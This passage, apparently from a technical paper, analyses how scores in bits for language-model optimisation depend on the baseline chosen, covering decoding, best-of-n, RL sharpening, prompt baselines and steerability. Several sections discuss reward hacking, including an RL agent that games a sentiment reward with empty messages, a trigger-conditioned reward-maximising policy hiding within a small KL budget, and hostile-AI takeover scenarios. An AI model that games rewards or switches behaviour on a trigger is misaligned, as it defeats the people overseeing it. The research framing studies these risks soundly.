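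A pretrained model may do badly at the door game because it continues documents. After an instruction to open door 7, it may write a second instruction or the next paragraph of a story about the room. If further training teaches it to carry out instructions, and its success rate rises from 2% to 90%, the score includes that improvement but not the ability to understand English or copy a command correctly, which the baseline model already has.

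The score therefore excludes everything learned in pretraining. Suppose a second system also opens door 7 in 90% of runs, but its pretrained model already did so and further training changed nothing. Each success then scores only 0.15 bits, even though the two systems may write identical replies. This score is right for a developer who wants to know what the last stage of training achieved, but it indicates very little about how capable the finished system is.

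The system gets credit for more when the baseline is a smaller or earlier model. If the smaller model had the same further training, the score measures the benefit of size. An earlier version of the same product usually differs in size, data and training, so the score measures only their combined effect. With a human baseline, the system gets credit only for doing better than people usually do, so an ability that nearly everyone has adds almost nothing to the score. The table gives invented success rates for the door game.

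| Source of the baseline replies | Baseline probability of success, b | Score for opening door 7 | Expected score of the 90% system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system's own pretrained model | 0.02 | 5.64 bits | 5.08 bits |
| A smaller model with the same further training | 0.30 | 1.74 bits | 1.56 bits |
| Last year's version of the system | 0.80 | 0.32 bits | 0.29 bits |
| People asked to play the game | 0.99 | 0.014 bits | 0.013 bits |

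The system in the last row does worse than people do, which the uncorrected score can't show.

Even "the model before further training" can be ambiguous. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) compares RL with what it calls base models, but one of these, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, had already been trained to follow instructions, as its name suggests. A score against that model measures only the later RL and leaves out the instruction training, which a score against a purely pretrained model would include.

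### Decoding settings

A language model supplies probabilities for the next token, and a separate procedure uses them to pick one. The settings of this procedure are part of the baseline. The most familiar setting is the temperature, τ. The procedure raises each next-token probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, a lower one favours the likelier tokens, and in the limit of zero the procedure always picks the likeliest.

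Suppose a baseline model starts its reply with the door 7 command 2% of the time, and the first token determines whether the door opens. If the other 98% of the probability is on a single alternative, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces b, the baseline probability of opening door 7, to 0.0004, and opening the door scores 11.2 bits instead of 5.6. If the 98% is spread evenly over 98 alternatives, the command is the most likely start, so the same change raises b to 0.039 and the score falls to 4.7 bits. At temperature zero the first model never opens door 7 and the second always does, so opening it scores infinitely many bits against the first model and zero against the second.

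Temperature also has a large effect on real models. Karan and Du tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, on 500 competition problems. It solved 49.6% of them with ordinary sampling and 69.0% at low temperature. For a problem drawn at random from this set, a success counts as 1.01 bits against the first baseline and 0.54 against the second. But lower temperatures don't always help. On a test of general helpfulness with 805 prompts, a related model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 7.05 with ordinary sampling and 5.29 at low temperature.

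A baseline can also favour replies that are likely as a whole, by raising the probability of each complete reply to a power and then rescaling. Karan and Du call the result a power distribution and show that it differs from low-temperature sampling. Suppose a model starts with token A 44% of the time, after which only one continuation is possible, and with token B 56% of the time, after which two continuations are equally likely. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of starting with A falls to 38%, because B is the more likely first token. Squaring the probabilities of the three complete replies and rescaling instead raises it to 55%, because the reply that starts with A is the most likely of the three. If only that reply succeeds, a success scores 1.18 bits against the original model, 1.39 against the low-temperature version and 0.86 against the power distribution, even though all three baselines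 use the same trained model.

### Best-of-n sampling and its two bit counts

Best-of-n sampling gets better replies from a model without training it, by drawing n replies to the same prompt, ranking them and keeping the best. The natural baseline is a single reply from the same model. The procedure is simple enough that we can calculate exactly how many bits it adds, but the number depends on whether we use expected optimisation power or KL divergence, which compares how often the procedure and the baseline produce each reply.

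Suppose first that no two replies rank equally and that no single reply has more than a tiny probability. Let u be the fraction of the baseline's replies that rank below a given reply. The tail probability of that reply is then 1 − u. Replacing each reply's reward with its u makes the baseline uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the original scale of rewards. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same conversion.

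The best of n replies is below a level u only if all n of them are, which has probability uⁿ. The density of the best reply is therefore nuⁿ⁻¹, against a baseline density of 1. The average of ln u for the best reply is −1/n, so the KL divergence is

KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n nats.

For expected optimisation power, we need the average of −ln(1 − u). A single baseline reply scores more than s nats with probability e⁻ˢ. This is also the distribution of the waiting time for a random event that happens once per minute on average. The score of the best of n replies therefore behaves like the time until the last of n such events, all starting together. On average the first takes 1/n of a minute, the next takes another 1/(n − 1), and so on, until the last takes one more minute. The expected score is

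Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n nats,

which is the nth harmonic number. The table converts both quantities to bits.

| Replies drawn, n | KL divergence | Expected optimisation power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 1.44 bits |
| 4 | 0.92 bits | 3.01 bits |
| 16 | 2.65 bits | 4.88 bits |
| 100 | 5.22 bits | 7.48 bits |
| 1,000 | 8.52 bits | 10.80 bits |

Best-of-16 sampling scores 2.6 bits of KL divergence and 4.9 bits of optimisation power. Part of the gap is the 1.44 bits of optimisation power that any baseline scores on average against itself on a scale without ties. The rest arises because a lucky reply can add more to optimisation power than to KL divergence. Best-of-16 makes no reply more than 16 times as likely as before, so no run can add more than 4 bits to the KL divergence. But if one of the 16 replies is in the baseline's top thousandth, that run adds at least 10 bits to optimisation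 power. As the number of replies grows, the gap between the two averages approaches 2.28 bits.

Neither kind of bit can be summed over successive improvements. Suppose one system returns the best of 4 replies from a model, and a second system returns the best of 4 outputs from the first. The second system is equivalent to best-of-16 from the original model. Each system's output distribution has a KL divergence of 0.92 bits from the one before it, for a total of 1.84, but the divergence of the whole procedure is 2.65. Each step has an expected optimisation power of 3.01 bits, for a total of 6.01, but the whole procedure has 4.88. A developer who scores each version of a model against the previous one therefore can't add the scores to get the latest version's score against the first.

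A win rate also depends on the choice of baseline, because it is the probability that a reply beats a random reply from the baseline. When there are no ties, this equals the average of u. For best-of-n it is n/(n + 1), or 94% for 16 replies. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that win rates are often more meaningful than average rewards, because people and models usually judge replies by comparing them in pairs. Most of their analysis compares a system with the model that supplied the samples, but they note that practical tests often use a strong outside model such as GPT-4.

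### Why the KL formula is only an upper bound

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that ln n − (n − 1)/n is only an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling. Many papers have treated it as exact. The paper gives the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse output only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. As n grows, the better output becomes nearly certain and the KL divergence approaches 1 bit, but never exceeds it. The formula gives 2.65 bits for n = 16 and grows without limit.

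Suppose each possible reply has its own segment on a line from 0 to 1, ordered from the worst reply on the left to the best on the right, and each segment's length is the reply's baseline probability. Drawing a reply is then equivalent to picking a random point on the line. Best-of-n picks n points and keeps the rightmost, and the formula gives the exact KL divergence for the position of that point. But we see only the reply, so if two points fall in the same segment, choosing the one further right changes nothing. Ignoring the position within each segment can reduce the divergence but can't increase it, so the formula gives an upper bound on the divergence for replies.

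The formula is therefore accurate if the model is unlikely to produce the same reply twice in n draws. Beirami and colleagues show that if no reply has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats. For 16 draws and δ of one in a million, this bound is less than 0.0005 nats. The error is large when the best reply is so common that n draws will probably include it several times. In tests with Google's Gemma 9B, they found that the formula was already loose at about 20 draws for prompts with predictable answers, such as "What is the capital of France?"

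*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) restates the bound and notes that it is tight under some assumptions. The pass-or-fail door game is far from meeting them. If the baseline succeeds 2% of the time, best-of-16 succeeds 27.6% of the time. Its KL divergence is 0.73 bits, compared with a bound of 2.65 bits, and its expected optimisation power is 1.56 bits, compared with the 4.88 bits given by the harmonic number. When there are ties, the harmonic number is only an upper bound, because replies that tie with the chosen one count as at least as good, which raises the tail probability.

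The two kinds of bits agree if one keeps drawing until door 7 opens instead of stopping after a fixed number of tries. This takes 50 draws on average. Beirami and colleagues show that the KL divergence of such a procedure is ln(1/b), which here is 5.64 bits. Every run succeeds, so the expected optimisation power is also 5.64 bits.

### Rewording counts as divergence

The segments on the line are a case of a more general rule, which is that sorting results into groups can't increase KL divergence. In the door game, each reply leads to one outcome, so we can split the divergence exactly:

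KL over strings = KL over outcomes + average KL of the wording within each outcome.

The last term can't be negative. It is zero only if the system's successful replies have the same distribution of wordings as the baseline's successful replies, and the same is true of their failed replies. Best-of-n meets this condition if it breaks ties at random, because it then has no preference among successful replies. Its divergence in the door game is 0.73 bits, whether measured over strings or over outcomes.

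Training usually changes the wording too. Suppose the baseline opens door 7 in 2% of its replies, and one in eight of those replies is just the bare command. A system that always replies with the bare command has a divergence of log₂ 50 = 5.64 bits over outcomes and log₂ 400 = 8.64 bits over strings. The extra 3 bits come from omitting the greeting and the explanation. A system can also be far from the baseline without being any better at the game. If it opens every door exactly as often as the baseline but starts each reply with a phrase that the baseline uses once in 1,000 replies, it has about 10 bits of divergence over strings and none over outcomes.

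KL divergence over strings is a poor substitute for optimisation power for measuring how much a training method achieved, but it can still give an upper bound on optimisation power. If a system always succeeds, its expected optimisation power equals the KL divergence over success and failure, which can't exceed the KL divergence over strings.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or sharpen existing ones?

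RL for language models often includes a penalty for diverging from the original model. The best possible policy under such a penalty has a simple form, given by Beirami and colleagues:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Here π₀(y) is the original model's probability for reply y, r(y) is the reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If opening door 7 earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, the formula multiplies the weight of every successful reply by the same factor. Raising the success rate from 2% to 90% requires a factor of 441. The successful replies keep their original proportions relative to one another, and a reply with zero probability in the original model still has zero probability.

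In this ideal case RL only reweights what the model could already write, and best-of-n sampling can do nearly the same thing. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that the per-token divergence between the two methods shrinks to zero as replies get longer. Their proof assumes that each token depends on a limited stretch of earlier text and that the reward is a sum of local rewards. It also requires n to grow exponentially with the length of the reply. With a budget of 0.1 nats per token, a 200-token reply would need e²⁰, or about 485 million, samples.

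Actual training may not reach the ideal policy, and researchers disagree about whether it gives models new abilities or mainly "sharpens" them by concentrating probability on replies that were already likely. One way to investigate this is to measure pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Karan and Du summarise two 2025 papers, led by Andre He and Yuda Song, in which models solved more problems before RL than after it when k was large. The trained models did better with a single attempt but gave less varied answers. A third 2025 paper, led by Yang Yue, found that the reasoning of RL-trained models consisted mostly of text to which the original model already assigned high probability.

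Karan and Du asked whether better sampling alone could match RL. They used the power distribution with an exponent of 4, which strongly favours replies with a high overall probability under the original model. Sampling from it exactly is impractical, so their algorithm repeatedly picks a random position in a draft, rewrites everything after it, and uses the original model's probabilities to decide whether to keep the new version. It uses no rewards or correct answers. They estimate that it generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

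They compared this method with GRPO, a standard RL algorithm, which they ran on the training problems of a mathematics benchmark. The table shows the percentages of the 500 mathematics problems and of 164 programming problems that were solved with one final answer per problem.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power distribution | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
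| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, programming | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, programming | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, mathematics | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, programming | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

For the two Qwen models, most of the improvement in mathematics was available without RL. If we again treat the test as a single task with a randomly drawn problem, the RL-trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B has an expected optimisation power of 0.79 bits against ordinary sampling, 0.42 against low-temperature sampling and 0.33 against the power distribution. In pass@k tests on the same problems, the RL-trained model's advantage faded as k grew, while the power distribution continued to do well and at large k solved about as many problems as the original model.

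The Phi results are weaker evidence, because RL hardly improved that model even at the mathematics it was trained on. Its programming score fell from 21.3% to 13.4%, and its expected optimisation power on that test is 0.30 bits, compared with 0.48 bits for the original model measured against itself. Without that comparison, 0.30 bits could easily be mistaken for a small improvement.

These experiments are good evidence that RL mostly sharpened these particular models, but not that it always does. The models were small and from 2024, and the training used one algorithm and one set of mathematics problems. Two methods that solve the same percentage of problems may also solve them in different ways.

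Optimisation power helps clarify the disagreement. A language model gives nearly every string some positive probability, so an ability that is "not in" the original model is generally one that the model shows very rarely. If the original model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, solving it scores about 10 bits, and 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of including a success. Testing with k attempts therefore tends to find abilities that score up to about log₂ k bits. A gain of 30 bits would look like a new ability in any practical test, even if RL had only reweighted replies that the original model could already produce.

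### Bits relative to human text

A pretrained model only approximates the distribution of text people write. That distribution could itself be the baseline, but nobody can calculate its probabilities, and it isn't always clear what it includes. The text that follows a door puzzle on the internet may be a solution, a complaint or an advertisement, whereas a person asked to play the game will nearly always give the command. Both are human baselines, but the same success could score many bits against the first and almost none against the second.

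Human text is the implicit baseline in a discussion about whether language models could help make advanced AI safe. One proposal is to ask a model to predict research that people will publish in the future, for instance by giving it a researcher's name and a date of 2050. But a hostile AI may have taken over by then, in which case an accurate prediction might be the text that AI would write.

One objection to having a language model predict future research is that the danger grows with the number of bits of optimisation required. If humanity's default chance of avoiding disaster is 1/32, reaching a future where it succeeds takes 5 bits. The more bits we need, the further the model has to go from its training text, and the less we can trust its prediction. Asking for a research post from next year is therefore safer than asking for one from 2050. On this view, the method can safely supply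 only a few bits, so it works mainly if humanity is already close to solving the problem.

One person replied to this argument by pointing out that a text can be improbable without requiring much optimisation. Suppose a prompt describes 20 days of weather that alternate between rain and sun. If both are equally likely each day, this sequence has a probability of about one in a million, or 20 bits, but predicting what people would write about it isn't hard. The prompt could also describe weather that affected turnout in important elections and led to strict regulation of AI. This might make a hostile AI less likely in the predicted world without requiring the model to do anything extraordinary. They conceded that the model might instead infer that a powerful AI was controlling the weather.

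The reply is right that the number of bits doesn't determine the danger, which depends on what else could explain the improbable text. But other explanations become more important as the bits increase. Suppose the model initially assigns a probability of 2⁻²⁵ to an AI that controls the weather and would certainly produce the alternating pattern. After 20 days of the pattern, chance is still 32 times as likely an explanation as the AI, but after 30 days the AI is 32 times as likely as chance. The original argument is therefore more convincing for extremely improbable prompts than for mildly improbable ones.

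Another response is to avoid asking for unusual texts, and instead have a model imitate present-day researchers, produce a very large number of ordinary ideas and pass on the best. By the earlier calculation, the best of 1,000 drafts scores 10.8 bits on average against a single draft. Someone must rank the drafts accurately, which may be hard for research that nobody knows how to do yet. Khalaf and colleagues show that if the ranking is only a proxy for real quality, real quality may rise and then fall as the number of drafts grows, while the bits measured on the proxy keep increasing.

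### When a small divergence permits very different behaviour

Developers often limit a system's KL divergence from a trusted model to keep the system safe. If the trusted model almost never does something terrible, a system with a small divergence from it must also do it rarely. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this reasoning can fail when the trusted model is only an imitation of trustworthy people.

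One reason for the failure is that KL divergences don't combine like distances. Suppose people never open door 8, but an imitator trained on their choices opens it 1% of the time because those choices don't prove that they never would. The people's divergence from the imitator is only 0.014 bits. A system that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, since it sometimes does what they never do. Training the imitator makes the people's divergence from it small but doesn't limit the system's divergence from the people.

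The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues is about an ideal Bayesian imitator. It starts with every computer program that might describe how people act, and gives each one a weight of 2^−n, where n is the program's length in bits. It then reduces the weights of programs that predict people's actions badly. Its prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

Suppose program A describes people perfectly. Program B is A with an added instruction to do whatever earns the most reward once the light in the room turns purple. If the light has never been purple, the two programs have made identical predictions, so past data cannot raise A's weight relative to B's. If the added instruction takes 30 bits, B's weight is at least 2⁻³⁰ times A's. The same holds for every other program and its modified version, so the modified versions together have at least 2⁻³⁰ of the total weight. A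 system that maximises reward once the light turns purple therefore has a divergence of at most about 30 bits from the imitator.

In the theorem, the length of the extra instruction is

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d bits.

K is the length of the shortest program that computes something. U is the goal, E is the unprecedented event, and d is a small constant for the code that searches for a good policy. The search also needs the number vξ, which is the value it aims for multiplied by the probability the imitator gave to everything that has happened so far. None of these terms depends on how safely the people behaved, and d doesn't depend on how long the system runs. The 30 bits in the example are the total for the system's whole lifetime. If it writes 1,000 replies of 200 tokens each, they average 0.00015 bits per token.

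More training data helps very little. As the data grows, the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complicated, so recognising it takes a longer program. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the program's length grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

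They also ran experiments with Mixtral, a pretrained model that was close to the state of the art at the time. An RL agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. The agent earned more reward when a separate program judged the student's replies to be more positive. Each conversation had 256 tokens, and the agent's total divergence from Mixtral was limited to either 10 or 20 nats (14 or 29 bits). The researchers ran four experiments with the smaller limit and three with the larger. They discarded one of the four because the agent hadn't learned much.

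With 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty messages. The student then usually sent an empty reply too, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came from the first few empty lines, because once a transcript contained several, Mixtral itself predicted more. With 10 nats, the agent tried the same strategy and succeeded some of the time. When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts, it preferred the 10-nat agent to unmodified Mixtral in only 15% of pairs, and the 20-nat agent in 11%.

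A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student, so they guess that the agent was further from human text than from Mixtral. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 10-nat agent produced empty lines about as often as in shorter ones, and the 20-nat agent produced them more often, although the divergence per token was lower. They therefore recommend looking at the total divergence instead of the average per token.

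The experiment supports only part of the theory. Mixtral isn't an ideal Bayesian imitator, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not test the claim that policies with nearly maximal reward tend to be simple. Silence is also a fairly mild failure. But the result shows that a simple pattern unlike human behaviour can take few bits to reach when the baseline is an imitator, and that RL can find it. A low optimisation-power score against an imitator is therefore weak evidence that people would often have done as well.

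Cohen and colleagues propose a different baseline, a "pessimistic" imitator that keeps only the programs that remain plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remainder. With high probability, it never makes an action more likely than the people it imitates would. A success therefore scores at least as many bits against this imitator as against the people, so using the imitator as the baseline can't make inhuman behaviour look ordinary. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for language models.

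The weights in the Bayesian imitator can also serve as a baseline without any human data. One proposed measure of goal-directed intelligence starts with the length of the shortest program that would do at least as well as the system. This length is roughly the system's optimisation power against programs chosen at random, with simpler programs more likely. The measure then subtracts the complexity of the system's goal and of its beliefs about the world, so that nobody can make a system look intelligent by inventing a goal to fit it. The sonnet-printing program, which had the highest possible MEG, scores close to zero on this measure because describing its goal takes about as many bits as writing the program. In the door game, the shortest successful program just prints the command for door 7, so any system that reliably opens the door gets the same low score, whether it is a large language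 model or a one-line script. Changing the programming language changes the lengths by at most a constant, but no general method can find the shortest program for a task.

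## What is measured when the baseline is the same model with a different prompt?

A baseline that is the same model with a different prompt has the same weights, vocabulary and decoding settings as the system, so the score measures only the effect of changing the prompt. Everitt and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they urged a model to try harder.

The experimenter still has to decide how to change the prompt. They can delete all of it, delete only the goal, ask for a random choice or substitute another goal. Each option gives a different score in the eight-door game.

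### Deleting the whole prompt

An empty prompt doesn't mention the doors. Suppose that one reply in a billion happens to open door 7. Opening it on request then scores 29.9 bits. But a system that knew the commands and picked one at random would open door 7 one time in eight. About 27 of the 30 bits therefore come from the description of the game, and 3 from the instruction to open door 7.

An empty prompt is a sensible baseline for measuring what the whole prompt achieves, but it is often not quite empty. Chat software usually wraps the user's text in a template that marks whose turn it is, and a developer may add standing instructions, called a system prompt. Two evaluators who both report an "empty prompt" may therefore have used different baselines.

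### Deleting only the goal

A closer comparison keeps the description of the doors and their commands and removes only the instruction to open door 7. Suppose 95% of the replies to this shorter prompt contain a valid command, spread evenly over the eight doors. Then b is 0.95/8 = 0.119, and opening door 7 scores 3.1 bits. This is slightly more than the 3 bits for a uniform choice among eight commands, because 5% of the baseline's replies open nothing.

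The wording of the description can greatly change the score. The description might use the door 7 command as its example of a command, or mention that there is light under door 7. If the baseline then opens door 7 in 40% of its replies, the score falls to 1.3 bits, although the system behaves as before. The lower figure correctly measures what the instruction added, but it is misleading as a measure of how well the system can hit a chosen door.

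Models are good at inferring a missing goal from the rest of the prompt. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) gave language models the answer choices from multiple-choice tests without the questions, on the expectation that they would then be guessing. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) did the same with 12 newer models and 1,000 questions from each of three tests, and all the models scored well above chance. GPT-5 answered 55.7% of the grade-school science questions correctly without seeing them. If GPT-5's replies were the baseline, a correct answer to a randomly drawn question would score 0.84 bits, compared with 2 bits if the baseline were a uniform guess among four choices.

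Some of this success came from simple cues, such as one choice being unlike the others. But the models' written reasoning often included a guess at the missing question. On the science test, the guesses matched the real question 83% of the time when the model answered correctly, and 9% of the time when it did not. Balepur and colleagues could not rule out that the training data included some of the questions, though no guess repeated the original word for word. Their prompt also told the models to use any strategy necessary, so an ordinary prompt without a goal may lead to less guessing.

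An evaluator can test for this problem. *BenchMarker* (2026) includes a prompt for a model to answer without the question and then guess what the question was, and a second prompt for a model to judge whether the guess is right. For the door game, the evaluator could show a model the description many times and ask which door the writer probably wants open. If the model names door 7 much more often than one time in eight, the description gives away the goal.

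A model may also respond to a missing goal by asking for one. Suppose 80% of the baseline's replies ask which door to open, and the other 20% open the doors equally often. Then b is 0.025 and opening door 7 scores 5.3 bits. About 2.3 of those bits arise only because the baseline usually asks instead of opening a door. Counting only replies with a valid command would bring the score back to 3 bits but hide how rarely the baseline acts, so it is better to report the share of valid replies alongside the score.

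### Asking for a random choice

We could stop the model asking questions by telling it to open a door at random, but language models are bad at choosing randomly. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) calculated the probability that each of 18 families of models gave to each whole number when asked for a random one. In all 15 families where Ansari could compare a pretrained model with a version trained to follow instructions, the instruction-trained version was less uniform.

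When asked to pick a number from 1 to 10, instruction-trained models were most likely to answer 7 in 28 of 33 set-ups. When the range was 1 to 30, one version of Google's Gemma 3 put practically all its probability on 17 once Ansari had started its reply with "Answer:". Against that baseline, choosing 17 would score almost no bits and any other choice would score a huge number. Raising the temperature does not solve this, since *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) found that the bias remained strong even at very high temperatures.

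The instruction-trained models also almost never chose the first or last number in a range. Ansari did not test the range 1 to 8, but suppose a model has a similar bias when choosing doors, opening door 7 in 60% of its "random" replies and door 8 in 0.1%. It would then score 0.7 bits for opening door 7 on request and 10 bits for opening door 8, although the two are equally easy.

Models can break the required format even when the request is this simple. The prompt asked for only a number, and Ansari measured how often the models complied. For the range 1 to 30, the share of valid replies varied from 21% to nearly 100% across the instruction-trained set-ups in the main analysis. Ansari left out three other set-ups with shares below 10% because their valid replies represented so little of what the models did. The Qwen3 models normally write out their reasoning first, so a number had almost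 no chance of appearing at the start of a reply until Ansari switched the reasoning off.

### Drawing the goal at random

A computer program can supply the randomness that the model lacks by picking one of the eight doors with equal probability and inserting its number into the usual instruction. The model then receives a complete, ordinary request, so its output need not include a guess at the goal or a question about it.

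Write g for the goal, p(g) for the probability of drawing it, and p(x|g) for the probability that outcome x follows when the prompt contains that goal. The baseline probability of x is

p(x) = Σ_g p(g) p(x|g).

Suppose the system opens whichever door the prompt names in 90% of runs, and its errors are spread evenly over the other seven. The program names door 7 one time in eight, and door 7 then opens with probability 0.9. Otherwise it opens by mistake with probability 0.1/7. This gives

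b = (1/8)(0.9) + (7/8)(0.1/7) = 0.125.

A success scores 3 bits, and the expected score is 2.7 bits. If a system opened door 7 whatever the prompt said, the baseline probability b would be 1 and the score would be zero, so this baseline gives no credit for a preference the system has under every prompt.

One can also average over all the goals, using the log-ratio from KL divergence in place of the tail probability. The result is the mutual information between the goal and the outcome:

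I(G;X) = Σ_g p(g) Σₓ p(x|g) log₂[p(x|g)/p(x)].

Mutual information is the average number of bits that the instruction provides about which door will open. A success is 0.9/0.125 = 7.2 times as likely with the matching instruction as with a random one, which contributes 2.85 bits. Each wrong door is 0.114 times as likely, which contributes −3.13 bits. The average is 0.9 × 2.85 − 0.1 × 3.13 = 2.25 bits. This equals the system's MEG with eight grouped actions, because the baseline is uniform over doors in both calculations.

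Mutual information is lower than the expected optimisation power of 2.7 bits because it includes a penalty for failures. Like MEG, it is zero for a system that opens doors at random, and it can be high for one that reliably does the wrong thing. For example, a system that always opens the door after the one it was told to open, and door 1 when told to open door 8, has the maximum mutual information of 3 bits but never opens the right door.

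Both measures depend on the list of goals. If the program named door 7 half the time and shared the other half among the remaining doors, b would be 0.457 and opening door 7 would score only 1.1 bits. With 64 equally likely doors, the mutual information could reach 6 bits. The door game comes with a list of doors, but there is no such list of everything a user might ask a chatbot to do. Any list of requests may also include some that the model refuses, and each refusal lowers b and raises the score of the goal being measured.

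### Asking for the opposite

The last option is a baseline prompt that tells the model to keep door 7 shut. If the model opens the door anyway in 0.5% of runs, b is 0.005 and opening door 7 on request scores 7.6 bits. The same success scored 3.1 bits against the even-handed prompt without a goal. The extra 4.6 bits come from the model's ability to avoid door 7, so this baseline measures the whole range over which instructions can move the outcome.

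A model that follows instructions better therefore scores higher, both because it opens the door more often when asked to and because it opens it less often when told not to. If it never opens the door when told not to, the score is infinite. A clumsy refusal can lower the score. If the model writes "I will not use" followed by the door 7 command, the door opens, because the first command in a reply always takes effect.

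Many goals have no obvious opposite. The opposite of writing a good story could be writing a bad one, writing something else or writing nothing. The opposite of a harmless request may be harmful, and then the model may refuse it. The table gives the scores for all these prompts, using the invented success rates above.

| Prompt used for the baseline | Baseline probability of success, b | Score for opening door 7 | Expected score of the 90% system |
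|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 10⁻⁹ | 29.9 bits | 26.9 bits |
| "Keep door 7 shut" | 0.005 | 7.6 bits | 6.9 bits |
| No goal, but most replies ask for one | 0.025 | 5.3 bits | 4.8 bits |
| No goal, doors equally likely | 0.119 | 3.1 bits | 2.8 bits |
| A door drawn by a program | 0.125 | 3 bits | 2.7 bits |
| No goal, but the wording favours door 7 | 0.40 | 1.3 bits | 1.2 bits |
| "Open a door at random" | 0.60 | 0.7 bits | 0.7 bits |

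### Distance from an unsteered profile

Studies of steerability, or how well prompts and other methods can control a model, also need a baseline. *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (Miehling, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) uses the model's behaviour without any steering. It tests six models from Meta, IBM and Microsoft on 32 traits and attitudes, such as agreeableness, narcissism and risk-seeking.

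"Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models" steers a model by putting a few statements about a trait in its system prompt as principles to follow. For conscientiousness, one statement is that it is important to do a thorough job. The paper then asks the model whether it would say other statements about the same trait, and compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to get each answer. From the answers it estimates an evaluation profile, a distribution over how likely the model is to show the trait. The base profile comes from the same questions without the principles.

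Their steerability index for the positive direction is

γ⁺ = [W(p, p⁺) − W(pₖ, p⁺)] / W(p⁺, p⁻).

p is the base profile and pₖ is the profile after k steering statements. p⁺ is the profile the model would have if every answer showed the trait, and p⁻ is the profile it would have if none did. W is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If we ignore the spread of the profiles and put the extremes at 1 and 0, the index is the steered probability minus the unsteered one. A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has an index of 0.2.

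Miehling and colleagues call W(p, p⁺) the steering capacity, meaning the room left for steering. More generally, the term means how far a system can actually move outcomes towards a goal, relative to a stated baseline.

Some base profiles were so near the maximum that prompting could barely raise them. Phi-3-mini's profile for openness averaged 0.974, so its positive index could not reach 0.03 however well the prompts worked. An answer that shows openness would score only 0.04 bits against this baseline. Miehling and colleagues' formula divides by roughly the same full range for every model, so a model that starts near the maximum gets a low index even if it follows every instruction, although they write that taking the baseline into account allows a uniform comparison across models. Dividing by the remaining distance to the maximum would correct for this, but the ratio would be very unstable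 when that distance is tiny.

With one steering statement, Llama-3-8B moved by an average of 0.22 in the positive direction and 0.56 in the negative, while Granite-7B moved by 0.05 and 0.16. More statements usually had a larger effect, though not always, and the more advanced models moved further and levelled off after fewer statements. Miehling and colleagues conclude that current models are hard to steer along many dimensions, and harder in one direction than the other.

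Llama-3-8B's base profiles average 0.75 over the 32 traits, which leaves three times as much room to move down as up and may explain much of this asymmetry. Granite-13B starts from a similar average of 0.72 but moved up by 0.12 and down by only 0.15, so the difference in room cannot be the whole explanation. These comparisons are rough because the published average indices cover only some of the traits.

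The forced choice between "yes" and "no" also affects the baseline. When the researchers asked Llama-3-8B in open form whether it often starts arguments, the unsteered model replied that it is an AI assistant without personal interactions. With one steering statement, it gave a definite answer in either direction. Llama-3-8B's base profile for agreeableness, 0.978, therefore describes answers that the model might not give if it could write freely. The researchers also tried reading answers from the models' written output, but many models followed the format much less reliably after steering statements were added, so a steered model could score worse only because its answers were unreadable.

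Later tools still use the unsteered model as the reference. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compares a model's reply to an input with its reply to the same input when a prompt describing the target concept is added. *AI Steerability 360* (2026) plots results against unsteered behaviour, and gives an example in which steering beyond a certain strength makes a model worse at the instructions it was meant to follow.

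### Miscalibration and side effects

In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) measured steering from a source text instead of from a model's usual behaviour. They asked models to rewrite news articles, stories and other texts to change up to three of four attributes: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Each attribute is scored from 0 to 1, so the source text, the requested text and the model's rewrite are points in one space. The steering error is the distance from the rewrite to the request.

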